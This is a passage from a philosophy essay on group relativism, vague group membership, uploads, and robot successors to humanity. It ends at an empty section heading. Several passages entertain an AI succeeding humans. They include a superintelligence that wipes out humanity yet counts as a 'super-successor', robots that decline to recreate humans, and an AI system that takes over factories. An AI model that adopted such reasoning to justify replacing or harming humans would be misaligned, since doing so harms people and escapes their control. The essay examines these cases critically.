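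Treating connectedness as a matter of degree handles the cases about persons neatly. Dave's upload carries everything that Dave carried, so gradual uploading loses nothing. In the Combined Spectrum, connectedness falls a little with each case, so no borderline is needed. BioDave and DigiDave each begin with half the credit for Dave's pattern. This is all consistent with the logic of identity, because being connected to something to a certain degree is a different relation from being identical with it.

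Hendrycks extends the theory to communities, which have patterns of shared laws, memories and trust. He thinks officials should judge policies by the wellbeing of those who carry the existing community's pattern, and that AIs can become carriers gradually, through shared history. He also argues that this protects humans from replacement. Suppose M newcomers join N existing members and share only generic information with them, such as a common language. If this information makes up a fraction g of the community's pattern, the effect on the community's interest is roughly

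g × M/(N + M) × (w_new − w_old),

where w_new and w_old are the average wellbeing of newcomers and existing members. Hendrycks considers newcomers whose lives are barely worth living, so the result is negative however many of them there are. But if uploads were happier than biological people, the same formula would count their arrival as an improvement.

Biological people would still matter for whatever only they carried, but after non-destructive uploading that might be very little. Hendrycks compares deleting redundant copies of an AI to closing browser tabs. He says a community should protect living people in their current form because each is the densest carrier of her own pattern, but a perfect upload would at first carry just as much of that pattern.

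Eigenism weights people's wellbeing, not their opinions, so a group relativist would have to adapt it. She might give each being a say in the community's standards in proportion to its connectedness. In the divided population, suppose the original pattern had 100 equally important pieces, which everyone in both halves still carries. Since the split, each half has added 100 pieces of its own, and the halves are still the same size. Each half then gets half the credit for the old pieces and all the credit for its own new ones.

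| Pattern used as the standard | Biological half's share | Uploaded half's share |
|---|---|---|
| The community before the split | 50% | 50% |
| The biological half today | 75% | 25% |
| The uploaded half today | 25% | 75% |

If each half's say depends on its share of membership, the biological half has more say when membership is measured from its own pattern, the uploads have more when it is measured from theirs, and the two have equal say when it is measured from the original pattern. Grading membership helps with the sorites argument, since no single step has to take a successor from full membership to none. But a relativist still has to choose which pattern to measure from, and this is much the same choice as deciding whose standards "wrong for us" refers to.

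## A society of humans, hybrids and uploads: when a vague boundary makes the verdict indeterminate

Even a relativist who has chosen a standard for membership will meet people who are borderline cases. How much this matters depends on how many there are and what they think. An invented society can illustrate this.

Suppose 1,000 people live together, and we rank them by how much of their thinking is artificial. The first 500 are humans. The next 300 are hybrids, ranging from a woman with a small memory implant to a man who leaves nearly all his decisions to AI systems. The last 200 are uploads. Someone proposes that uploads should replace the remaining humans. Thirty per cent of the humans accept the proposal, as do 80 per cent of the hybrids and 90 per cent of the uploads, and the supporters are evenly spread within each group.

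Suppose also that the society's moral code permits replacement if more than half of the members accept it, and otherwise forbids it. This rule lets us work out the verdict for any boundary, but it greatly simplifies real relativist theories. Copp, for example, asks which code a society needs, and counting members leaves out Sodoma's worries about power.

| Last member | Members who accept replacement | Support | Verdict |
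|---|---|---|---|
| Person 500 | 150 | 30% | Wrong |
| Person 650 | 270 | 41.5% | Wrong |
| Person 800 | 390 | 48.75% | Wrong |
| Person 900 | 480 | 53.3% | Permissible |
| Person 1,000 | 570 | 57% | Permissible |

The majority changes just past person 825. If we treat the percentages as exact at every point, support is exactly half when 25 uploads belong and more than half when 26 do.

### When the boundary matters

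Among the humans, 350 oppose replacement and 150 accept it, so the opponents lead by 200. Among the hybrids, 240 accept it and 60 oppose it, so admitting all of them cuts the lead by 180, to 20. Nine in ten uploads accept it, so every ten admitted cut the lead by another eight. Admitting 25 uploads therefore removes the lead.

An admissible boundary is a precise way of drawing a vague line that respects all the clear cases. The humans clearly belong, so every admissible boundary includes them all. Suppose the uploads are clearly outside and the hybrids are all borderline. The line may then fall anywhere from person 500 to person 800, and support for replacement never rises above 48.75 per cent. Replacement is wrong on every admissible boundary, so the verdict is determinate even though it is unclear who belongs. If the uploads are borderline too, replacement is wrong on some admissible boundaries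 and permissible on others, so the verdict is indeterminate.

Vague membership makes a verdict indeterminate if and only if at least two admissible boundaries give different verdicts. Under a majority rule, this requires enough borderline people who disagree with the clear members. In this society, 200 borderline people could not produce a majority for replacement even if they all accepted it, because the human opponents lead by 200. A million borderline people who condemned replacement would not change the verdict either.

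By the society's standards, replacement is permissible if person 826, the twenty-sixth upload, is a member and wrong if she isn't, so the verdict is exactly as vague as her membership.

A relativist may find it hard to maintain that the uploads are clearly outside "us" while the hybrids are borderline cases. Person 800 does almost all his thinking artificially, and person 801 does all of hers that way. The relativist could point out that only person 800 has a living brain, but someone who uploads a few neurons at a time loses her living brain gradually. So the line between borderline cases and clear outsiders seems to be vague as well, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to twilight, which lies between day and night but has no clear beginning. If it is unclear whether person 826 is a borderline case or a clear outsider, it is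 also unclear whether the verdict is indeterminate.

### Why hybrids are hard to place

The ranking assumes that people belong less clearly as more of their thinking becomes artificial. Dougherty points out in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* that vagueness need not come from a property that has degrees. Suppose a typical morally responsible person is rational, governs herself and can act on ethical reasons. Someone who fully has some of these capacities but lacks the others may be a borderline case.

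Hybrids could be borderline members in this way too, because they may meet some of the tests of upbringing, needs and regular contact but not others. A hybrid might have grown up in the society and need food and medicine, but spend all her time with AI systems elsewhere. An upload who still lives among the people he grew up with could be a clearer member than she is, even though he comes later in the ranking.

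If membership depends on a cluster of features like this, an admissible boundary need not cut the ranking at a single point. It might include the uploads but not the hybrids, and then 330 of 700 members, about 47 per cent, would accept replacement. Unless the boundary selects people for their opinions, neither hybrids alone nor uploads alone can overturn the humans' majority, so the verdict is indeterminate only if some admissible boundary includes people from both groups.

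The ranking may also be vague. Dougherty asks whether a man with 1,000 hairs spread across his head is balder than a man with 1,500 hairs clustered above his ears. Similarly, if one hybrid has an artificial memory and another lets a computer do her planning, it may be unclear whose thinking is more artificial. Their order hardly matters in this society, because opinion is the same across the whole range of hybrids. It would matter if those with artificial memories opposed replacement and those with artificial planning accepted it.

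### Truth on every admissible boundary

Philosophers disagree about what an indeterminate verdict is. Supervaluationists treat vagueness as a feature of language and hold that a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible boundary, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. On this view, "replacement is wrong by our standards" is true if the uploads are clearly outside "us", but neither true nor false if they are borderline.

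The theory preserves much ordinary reasoning. "Either replacement is wrong by our standards or it isn't" is true wherever the boundary is drawn, although neither half is true by itself. As long as membership follows the ranking, "if person 850 is one of us, so is person 840" is also true, even if both people are borderline. The society could therefore discuss replacement sensibly without first deciding who belongs.

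The main objection is that supervaluationists have to accept the sentence "someone in the ranking is the last member", because each admissible boundary has a last member, yet it isn't true of any particular person that she is the last. Supervaluationists reply that the boundary would be sharp only if this were true of a particular person. This reply is consistent, but it changes what "someone" seems to mean, since people normally expect a claim about someone to be true because of somebody in particular.

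Timothy Williamson raises a difficulty for supervaluationists about truth. It seems obvious that "replacement is wrong" is true if and only if replacement is wrong. If so, and if replacement either is or isn't wrong, then either "replacement is wrong" or its denial must be true. Supervaluationists deny this in borderline cases, so they have to give up that principle or say that truth is something other than truth on every boundary. This is especially awkward for group relativists, whose theory is about what makes moral judgments true.

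### A sharp line that nobody can know

Epistemicists, most famously Williamson, think that vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is a kind of ignorance of where those boundaries lie. On this view, some particular person is the last member of the society. If the uploads are borderline, replacement is either wrong or permissible by the society's standards, but nobody can find out which. If the uploads are clearly outside the society, people can know that replacement is wrong without knowing where the boundary is.

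Williamson explains the ignorance by how words get their meanings. A word's boundary depends on how all its speakers use it, in a way too complicated for us to predict where the boundary falls. Suppose the last member of "us" is person 840, and Ann believes this. If a few people had used "us" slightly differently, the last member might have been person 839, and Ann would still have believed it was person 840. She is right only by luck, so she does not know who the last member is.

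An epistemicist can still assign the verdict a probability. If the last member is equally likely to be anyone from person 500 to person 1,000, the probability that replacement is wrong is about 65 per cent. A supervaluationist can agree that replacement is wrong on about 65 per cent of these boundaries, but she would not call this the probability that it is wrong, because she thinks there is no hidden fact about where the boundary lies.

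The main objection to epistemicism is that it is hard to believe people's loose use of "us" picks out a last member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody could recognise the rule that leads from use to boundaries, because checking it would require already knowing where the boundaries are. *How to Resist Epistemicism* (MacFarlane 2019) argues that many rival theories also imply unknowable boundaries. For instance, a supervaluationist who accepts a definite set of admissible boundaries has to say which person is the first borderline case. MacFarlane rejects epistemicism, but he thinks that doing so requires a theory of meaning without unknowable boundaries.

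Dougherty describes a further problem. If epistemicism is right, it could be permissible to destroy one embryo to save a cat but impermissible to destroy another that is only microscopically more developed. This is odd because people usually think the difference between permissible and impermissible killing is enormous. In the invented society, moving the boundary by a single person could make it permissible to replace 500 humans. But this is partly due to the majority rule, because one vote can settle a close election even when everyone knows who the voters are. A code that depended on people's needs might be less sensitive to such small shifts.

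### Membership by degrees

Degree theorists hold that "person 826 is one of us" can be partly true. A relativist who agrees could weight each person's opinion by how true it is that the person is one of us, as with Hendrycks's connectedness. Suppose that humans have a weight of 1, hybrids 0.5 and uploads 0.1. Weighted support is then 150 + 120 + 18 = 288 out of 500 + 150 + 20 = 670, or about 43 per cent, so replacement is wrong. If hybrids have a weight of 0.8 and uploads 0.6, support is 450 out of 860, or about 52 per cent, so replacement is permissible.

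If h is the weight of a hybrid and u the weight of an upload, a majority accepts replacement when

180h + 160u > 200.

The numbers on the left are the supporters' leads among the hybrids and the uploads, and the number on the right is the opponents' lead among the humans. If the uploads have no weight, the left side cannot exceed 180, so replacement is wrong whatever weight the hybrids have. All three theories therefore agree that replacement is wrong if the uploads are clearly outside "us".

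When the uploads are borderline, the verdict depends on the weights, and it is hard to see what would justify choosing 0.5 and 0.1 over 0.8 and 0.6. The main objection to degree theories in general is that they require exact numbers where nobody has any basis for them. A sensible reply is that many sets of weights are admissible and the verdict is determinate only if they all agree, but this is supervaluationism applied to weights instead of boundaries. Degrees also don't remove sharp lines. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury complains that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", since a degree theory separates statements that are true to degree 0.6 from those that are slightly truer, and so on without end.

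Weighting opinions also differs from giving the verdict itself a degree of truth. Replacement is wrong if and only if person 826 does not belong. If she belongs to degree 0.6, then on the usual rule for "not", the judgment that replacement is wrong is true to degree 0.4. Weighting opinions hides this uncertainty by turning her fractional membership into a plain "permissible". But degrees of truth are hard to square with how people use "or". On the usual rule, an "or" statement is only as true as its truer half, so "either replacement is wrong by our standards or it isn't" would be true only to degree 0.6, though most people would accept it completely.

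### Why moral realists may need vagueness in the world

Moral words can be vague, just as "us" can. Dougherty (2013) notes in *Vague Value* that you may save a friend at the expense of a few strangers but not of very many. There seems to be no exact number at which this becomes wrong. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that such cases create a special problem for moral realists. Her opening example is Kidd's Orange Red, an apple that is neither clearly red nor clearly orange. People don't worry about whether to call the apple red, but they can lose sleep over whether an act is permissible.

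Schoenfield discusses robust moral realism, the view that moral truths are necessary and independent of how anyone thinks about them. She calls vagueness "ontic" if it would remain even for speakers who knew everything and whose language had just the terms needed to describe how things fundamentally are. She argues that if robust realism is true and morality is vague, the vagueness must be ontic, because neither language nor ignorance can explain it.

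In one of Schoenfield's cases, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and somewhere around 30 seconds it is unclear whether he may. Suppose it is unclear only because nobody has made "permissible" precise. Schoenfield then imagines a community, Liberal, that differs from ours only in applying the word slightly more generously, so it calls a 50-second diversion permissible and we would not. Either the word refers to something slightly different in Liberal, or it refers to the same thing in both communities.

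If the reference of "permissible" shifts with small differences in use, what people say in Liberal can be true. But then someone could settle a moral question by studying language. Schoenfield imagines Cheryl and her partner agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings surveys of how their community uses "permissible". They study the data, find that usage is consistent only with meanings of the word that apply to the abortion, and conclude that it is permissible. Schoenfield thinks a realist can't accept this way of settling the question, although it would be a reasonable way to settle whether someone is bald.

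If the reference of "permissible" stays the same despite such differences, something other than use must fix it. Perhaps the word refers to one property because that property is more natural than its rivals, or it refers to whatever fits its role in practical reasoning. These explanations work well if exactly one precise property qualifies, but then the word isn't vague in the way the linguistic theory requires. If it is indeterminate which property fits the role, then according to Schoenfield even a perfect language would contain vague moral terms, so the vagueness is in the world.

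She also rejects the view that moral vagueness is only ignorance. Williamson's explanation of the ignorance assumes that small differences in use change what a word refers to, so the anthropologist case applies to it too. Roy Sorensen suggests instead that nothing in the world makes borderline truths true, which would explain why nobody can know them. But his explanation relies on a connection between knowers and the facts that make contingent statements true, and realists think moral truths are necessary.

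Schoenfield argues by elimination and does not defend vagueness in the world itself (ontic vagueness). She allows that someone who finds such vagueness unacceptable could instead reject robust realism or deny that morality is vague.

### Replies on behalf of realism

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, thinks that the role of "wrong" in practical reasoning can keep its reference stable without making the vagueness ontic. Several precise properties might fit that role equally well, and it would then be indeterminate which of them "wrong" refers to. Sud admits that a realist who takes this view has to believe in a great many precise moral properties, such as wrong₁ and wrong₂, and that this may be unattractive. He adds that "being a person" and "being conscious" also seem to keep their reference when usage changes slightly, and also allow sorites arguments. If belonging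 to "us" required being a person, the same dispute would arise about who belongs.

In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, Hawthorne (2022) defends the view that moral vagueness is ignorance. On this view, borderline moral claims are true or false, and an all-knowing being could say which. He argues that the recent objections fail and that sorites arguments can teach us something about ethics. One reply to Schoenfield's story is that we might learn from surveys which property "permissible" refers to without learning whether a particular abortion has it. This is a good reply if the property is complicated, since we can know what a word refers to and still be unable to tell whether it applies. It is less convincing for the story as Schoenfield tells it, because the couple find that the abortion counts as permissible on every meaning compatible with usage.

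Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, accepts that the reference of moral terms can shift. The name "Madagascar" shifted without anyone deciding that it should. It once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island, reportedly because Marco Polo misunderstood sailors. Wen thinks "permissible" could shift in a similar way as people associate it with different acts. Their usage would contribute to the shift without controlling it, much as human activity contributes to global warming without controlling the temperature. Wen concludes that surveys of usage need not settle what is permissible.

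But Schoenfield's objection doesn't depend on whether speakers control what they mean. If other factors help fix the reference of "permissible", the anthropologist could bring data about those too, and it would seem just as strange for Cheryl to settle her question by reading them. Wen acknowledges that the account may suit a more modest realism better than a robust one.

Wen also suggests that if moral language changed radically, its speakers would probably be very different creatures, and a realist theory could still be true of each species' own morality. This fits a long succession quite well, since uploads who used "wrong" very differently from us might have a morality of their own rather than be mistaken about ours. This view is close to Agar's species-relativism, and it has the same difficulty with people who are not clearly one kind of creature or the other.

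### Whether relativists escape

A group relativist rejects robust realism, so she does not have to accept Schoenfield's conclusion. Suikkanen, in *Anti-luminosity and anti-realism in metaethics*, argues that relativism is compatible with any of the usual accounts of vagueness. It may seem odd for a relativist to believe in moral facts that nobody can know, because on her view moral facts come from people's own attitudes. But people do not always know their attitudes. Suikkanen adapts an argument of Williamson's to Darryl's case, in which four plausible claims conflict:

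1. Darryl may look away for one second.
2. Darryl may not look away for five minutes.
3. Whenever Darryl may look away for some time, we can know that he may.
4. If we know that he may look away for n seconds, he may also look away for n + 1 seconds.

The fourth claim rests on the idea that knowledge can't be a lucky guess. People who think 30 seconds is permissible tend to think the same of 31, and if they were wrong about 31, they would be right about 30 only by luck. By starting at one second and alternating between the third and fourth claims, we can conclude that five minutes is permissible, which contradicts the second claim. Suikkanen thinks the third claim is the best one to give up. A relativist can do so because a community's approval also weakens gradually as the diversion gets longer. For some lengths of time, the community may approve although nobody can know that it does, which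 would explain why the moral facts are unknowable there.

The same point means that the society of 1,000 could have an indeterminate verdict for another reason. Suppose everyone agrees that the humans and hybrids belong and the uploads do not. Of the 800 members, 390 accept replacement, 11 short of the 401 needed for a majority. If 11 others have such mixed feelings that it is unclear whether they accept it, the verdict is indeterminate even though membership is clear.

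Relying on the anthropologist is less awkward for a relativist than for a realist. If a society's standards depend on what its members accept, surveying them is an obvious way to find out what is wrong by those standards. But the relativist has to distinguish between surveying what people accept and surveying whom they call "us". After recording all 1,000 opinions about replacement, the anthropologist might report that speakers regularly use "us" to include the first 26 uploads, and that this is enough to make those uploads members. Replacement would then be permissible by "our" standards, although 350 of the 500 humans would still oppose it and the report would contain no new information about anyone's attitudes or needs.

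A relativist can reply that the report doesn't change any moral facts. Replacement is wrong relative to the standards of the first 800 people and permissible relative to those of all 1,000, and both facts hold however people use "us". The report only shows which fact people are stating when they say "replacement is wrong for us". This is correct, but on Velleman's account only the judgment about "us" guides action, so a serious practical verdict would still depend on how people use a pronoun.

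That fact may also be unstable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Diana Raffman's account, in which a speaker who goes through a sorites series case by case changes her view of the earlier cases when she finally switches answers. Someone who starts at the human end of the ranking and stops saying "one of us" at person 700 may now be inclined to exclude person 690, whom she included a moment ago. If she started from the upload end, she might well switch somewhere else. The anthropologist's results would then depend partly on the order of her questions.

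A relativist could make "us" less sensitive to usage by giving it a fixed role, as Sud does for "wrong". For example, "us" might refer to the group that needs a common code to live together, which is roughly how Copp defines a society. Whether person 826 belongs would then depend on what she needs and whom she has to cooperate with, however people use the word. I think this is the relativist's best answer, because needs and cooperation at least could matter morally. But several groups might fit the role equally well. The first 800 people might be able to live together under one code, and so might the first 900. It would then be indeterminate which group "us" refers to and, because the two groups reach opposite verdicts, whether replacement is wrong.

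This would not commit the relativist to vagueness in the world. Schoenfield's argument applies to fundamental moral facts, and a relativist does not have to think that societies are fundamental. A perfect language might describe all 1,000 people, their needs and their dealings with one another without having a word for "us".

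## Machines taught to carry on human culture

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) imagine humanoid robots that people build and teach to succeed them when the Earth is about to become uninhabitable for humans. Unlike the uploads in the society of 1,000, these robots would never have been human. They would have no human ancestors or human brains, but they would carry on human knowledge, habits and tastes. Whether humanity would continue in them depends on how "humanity" is defined, and philosophers who write about extinction define it in incompatible ways.

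### Robots as heirs

Lavazza and Vilaça start from the claim that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. If runaway climate change, an incurable virus or another threat makes extinction unavoidable, they think people should pass on as much of this value as they can. The threat would have to develop slowly, because a sudden nuclear war would leave only the successors that people had already prepared.

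In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) explain to a critic, Walter Glannon, that people would instruct an AI system to have dispositions typical of human beings, rather than upload anyone. A robot that succeeded a particular person would receive her memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, and its makers would work out her character from her life history. The model is Klara, a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who studies a seriously ill girl to take her place if she dies. Other robots would succeed nobody in particular and would have an average human psychology with some selected traits added. They would know what the world had been like before the extinction.

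People probably could not build billions of such robots, so someone would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to prefer the young, whether to exclude criminals, and whether people with the richest experience should come first. They doubt that voting could settle such questions. They would let a machine-learning algorithm choose the people and traits, and they hope it would be less biased than human experts. People could still vote on whether to rely on the algorithm. All the robots would presumably be rational, averse to harming others and inclined to appreciate what humans appreciate.

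The robots might not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that unconscious robots would preserve only part of what is valuable about human life. But such robots could still behave morally and add to human knowledge. They might even restart life from chemicals and speed up its evolution towards conscious beings like us.

### Erler's doubts

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes the proposal as an insurance policy and asks whether people should spend the resources on preventing extinction instead. Erler accepts that planning for the worst case may be wise, because nobody can be sure that prevention will succeed. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that people can pursue both aims, and that they themselves do not want to hasten extinction. Erler also responds to their earlier suggestion that a network of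 robots might thwart a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity, arguing that an AI able to do that could presumably have saved the humans as well.

Erler's main doubt is about consciousness. He thinks few people would want to live extra years as a sleepwalker to finish a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also sees little value in a world where unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep making advances in science and culture that no conscious being notices. If the robots were conscious and psychologically continuous with particular people, those people might survive as robots. Erler calls this a "benign" form of extinction, because humanity would disappear while its members survived. In their reply, Lavazza and Vilaça add that successors could be partly biological, with lab-grown human brain tissue connected to digital devices.

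Erler's argument about value is persuasive, but a group relativist also asks who sets the standards, and consciousness may matter less to that question. Unlike infants, unconscious robots might set standards without having moral status, since they could teach, follow and revise norms even if none of them could be harmed. Some relativists would deny that a robot without experiences can accept a norm. But on Copp's theory, the standards depend on which code a society needs, and robots that had to share scarce energy might well need one.

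### Rival definitions of humanity

Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'* begins with a dictionary definition of humanity as the collective of all living human beings. This makes extinction easy to identify, because humanity ends when the last person dies. But many philosophers seem to mean something more. Johann Frick, for example, imagines humans living in discrete generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that the previous one existed. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Lavazza and Vilaça describe the reverse case, in which much of the culture would survive without the species.

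Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. Toby Ord uses "humanity" for humans because they are the only known beings that respond to moral reasons, but would include any new kinds of moral agent that humans gave rise to. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes a similar definition from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who count *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Finneron-Burns herself requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing.

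| Definition of humanity | If conscious robots replace humans | If unconscious robots replace humans |
|---|---|---|
| All living humans | Ends | Ends |
| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Continues | Continues |
| Humans and new kinds of moral agent (Ord) | Continues if the robots are moral agents | Continues only if moral agency does not require consciousness |
| *Homo sapiens* and descendants of comparable moral status (Greaves and MacAskill) | Continues if the robots have that status | Probably ends |
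| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Ends | Ends |

Bostrom's definition has a strange result when combined with a minimal definition of extinction, on which a kind of thing is extinct if it once existed and no longer does. Torres points out that a superintelligent AI could then kill every human without causing human extinction, because the AI would be intelligent life that originated on Earth. Bostrom could still call this a catastrophe, because he uses the term "existential catastrophe" for some outcomes that humans survive, such as a small population barely getting by in misery.

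### Humans without humanity

Finneron-Burns tests the dictionary definition with three scenarios:

- **Last Man Standing.** A catastrophe leaves very few people, perhaps one man and one woman. They can meet their physical needs and reproduce, but they cannot rebuild the population.
- **The Stupid Virus.** A virus removes everyone's ability to reason. People no longer have complex language, art or science.
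- **Hell on Earth.** Everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government.

Humans still exist in all three scenarios, but she thinks humanity has ended in each. She infers that humanity includes at least some of what people can do and enjoy. If that were all it included, uploads or conscious AI systems could carry it on without any humans, so she adds human bodies to the definition. She concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction.

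In a footnote on Last Man Standing, Finneron-Burns compares asking how many humans make up humanity to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. One human may not be enough, but it is unclear whether two or three would be. She takes the lack of a clear answer as further evidence that the dictionary definition "lacks much useful meaning". This conclusion seems hasty, because "forest" is a useful word although nobody can say how many trees a forest needs. She herself later compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the dead ones. There is also a rough biological minimum for humans. According to Torres, the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist may be anywhere from 150 to 40,000 people.

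Her definition is vague in more ways than the one she rejects, because reason, culture and flourishing all come in degrees. Suppose the totalitarian government in Hell on Earth relaxes its rule a little each year for fifty years, until people are flourishing again. On her definition, humanity would have ended and then come back, but there would be no particular year in which it came back. This is odd, because extinction is normally permanent. It would be more natural to say that humanity survived the tyranny in a terrible condition.

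Finneron-Burns uses Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice" to explain why human bodies matter. From the point of view of the cosmos, it makes no difference whether humans or robots write symphonies, but it can matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. This fits group relativism, since it makes the value of human bodies a value for us. For the same reason, it can't determine who "we" are. In Lavazza and Vilaça's reading of Ishiguro, even the sick girl's parents could not tell the robot from their daughter. If people came to feel kinship with such robots, the boundary of "our own kind" would presumably move. Robots that felt kinship only with one another could also use Williams's argument to exclude humans.

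### Kinds of extinction

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, writes that humanity could undergo at least six kinds of extinction and defines three of them. Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction occurs if, in addition, humans leave no successors. In normative extinction, humans leave successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

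Lavazza and Vilaça's plan is meant to prevent final extinction once terminal extinction is unavoidable. If the robots were unconscious, anyone who thinks successors ought to be conscious would call the outcome normative extinction. Torres argues that many transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, object only to final and normative extinction, and would not mind if *Homo sapiens* disappeared as long as suitable successors took its place.

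If the robots' attempt to restart life eventually produced human beings, it would be unclear whether *Homo sapiens* had died out forever. The new people might even pass Agar's interbreeding test with the help of frozen human eggs or sperm, although they would not be descended from us.

The terms are not completely settled either. A comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* uses "terminal extinction" only for cases in which humans leave no successors, which Torres calls "final extinction". It also mentions "phyletic extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new posthuman species. This term fits Agar's enhanced people, but not robots that people build.

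### Torres and Vilaça on "digital eugenics"

Torres distinguishes three views of human extinction. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. Further-loss views also count what is lost with humanity, such as art, science and the happiness of future people. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humans no longer existed, though most oppose killing anyone to bring this about.

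Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, adds that knowing the end was near could cause extra despair. On an equivalence view, building robot successors could make extinction less bad only by consoling the last people. On a further-loss view, the robots might also save some of what would otherwise be lost.

In a footnote, Torres objects to the sort of "digital eugenics" that Lavazza and Vilaça's paper explores. (Lavazza peer-reviewed Torres's article.) *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (Vilaça, 2026) responds with three "warning signs". One is that Torres accuses bioethicists and philosophers of neglecting the subject but does not review what they have written. Vilaça's Google Scholar searches for "artificial superintelligence" with related terms returned 259 and 174 results. Another warning sign is that Torres relies on imagined superintelligences, which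 may distract people from threats with better evidence.

His last complaint is about the label. He quotes Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), according to which digital eugenicists "want to do away with biology altogether". Lavazza and Vilaça don't want this, since they consider robots only for a world where humans can't survive.

The search results prove little, because an article can mention superintelligence without discussing whether extinction would be bad. But Vilaça is right that the paper does not support extinction, and it is not digital eugenics by the definition he quotes. Still, the label has some basis, because the paper discusses which people deserve a successor and whether to exclude criminals. Many people would call choosing the traits of a future population in this way eugenics. They can object to that selection without claiming that the paper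 supports human extinction.

### Who brings up the robots

Patten's criterion, control over the upbringing of newcomers, gives another way to decide whether the robots continue humanity. Using it this way is an extrapolation, since Patten wrote about human peoples, and Lavazza and Vilaça do not apply his criterion to their robots.

Patten's broad notion of upbringing could plausibly include training a robot. If humans hold the key positions in that training, the first robots continue human culture, much as Quebec's secular generation continued the culture of its parents. Lavazza and Vilaça consider giving the robots a limited lifespan, which would lead them to build others. Each generation of robots would then bring up the next, and each would belong to the culture because existing members had brought it up, even if no humans were left.

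Lavazza and Vilaça admit that nobody can predict how the robots would behave once they began to interact. Competition for energy might make them aggressive, for example. By Patten's criterion, the robots would still be continuing human culture if they became aggressive, or even if they taught their successors to despise humans.

However, the chain could break at the start, because an algorithm would select the robots' traits. Lavazza and Vilaça favour the algorithm partly because it is external to disputes between cultures, and they want people to be able to interpret it. If humans set its goal, understand its reasoning and can reject its choices, they remain in control, as parents do when they follow a doctor's advice. But if people accepted whatever it chose, something that belonged to no human culture would have shaped the first generation.

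A break could also occur if the robots started up only after the last human had died and learned everything from a library. At best, this would revive human culture after an interruption. Later, an AI system built for another purpose might take over the factories and train the new robots itself. This would resemble a state taking children from a minority and raising them in its own schools.

There is also no single human culture for the robots to continue. If engineers from one country trained all the robots, that country's culture might continue while every other culture ended. If people from all cultures shared control, the robots would be shaped by conditions unlike those that shaped anyone before them, and they might continue each culture only to a small degree.

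For a group relativist, it matters whether robots that continue human culture also help set our standards. Suppose that after two centuries they learn how to recreate human beings but decide not to, because they see no use for humans. Most people today would probably call this wrong. But if the robots belong to our community, they are its only remaining members. If later standards also override earlier ones, the decision is not wrong by our standards.

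Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even a superintelligence that had wiped out humanity might be a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel and went on to have both good and bad descendants. If human control over its training made this AI one of us, and that gave it a say in our standards, its approval could make killing all humans permissible by "our" standards.

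A defender of Patten's criterion can reply that people would have trained the AI as a tool. French engineers who train a chess program do not make it French. Erler makes a similar point when he doubts that a system designed only for human use would have the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor. This is a good reply, but it means that the criterion works only if we already know which beings are newcomers to the community and which are merely things its members have made. This is obvious for children, but people would have to decide it for robots, and Ord would admit some that Finneron-Burns would not.

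### When the definition matters

Torres (2025) argues in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that the statement "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains it. One person who says this may want to preserve *Homo sapiens*, while another may be happy for a superior species to replace it.

The difference could affect what people fund. Suppose a foundation can fund one of three projects. The first would cut by 1 percentage point the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone and leaves no successors. The second would cut by 3 points the chance that intelligent machines replace humans. The third would build Lavazza and Vilaça's robots as a reserve. If "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, the second project reduces the risk of extinction three times as much as the first, and the third does not reduce it at all. If it means Earth-originating intelligent life,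 the second project does nothing to prevent extinction, whereas the third might prevent it even if every human died.

Finneron-Burns draws a similar conclusion. Since humans will almost certainly die out eventually, people who care only about intelligence, art and flourishing should perhaps focus on building machines that can carry these on. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further, offering an argument that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources.

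*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Andrew Critch and David Krueger, 2020) leaves open whether a world of emulations, or uploads, would count as human extinction. Researchers can leave the question open when they discuss a disaster that no emulations survive. But people comparing the prevention of extinction with other goals need to know which outcomes count as extinction, and a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum had to stipulate an answer.

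## An experiment with classmates, a remote tribe and extraterrestrials

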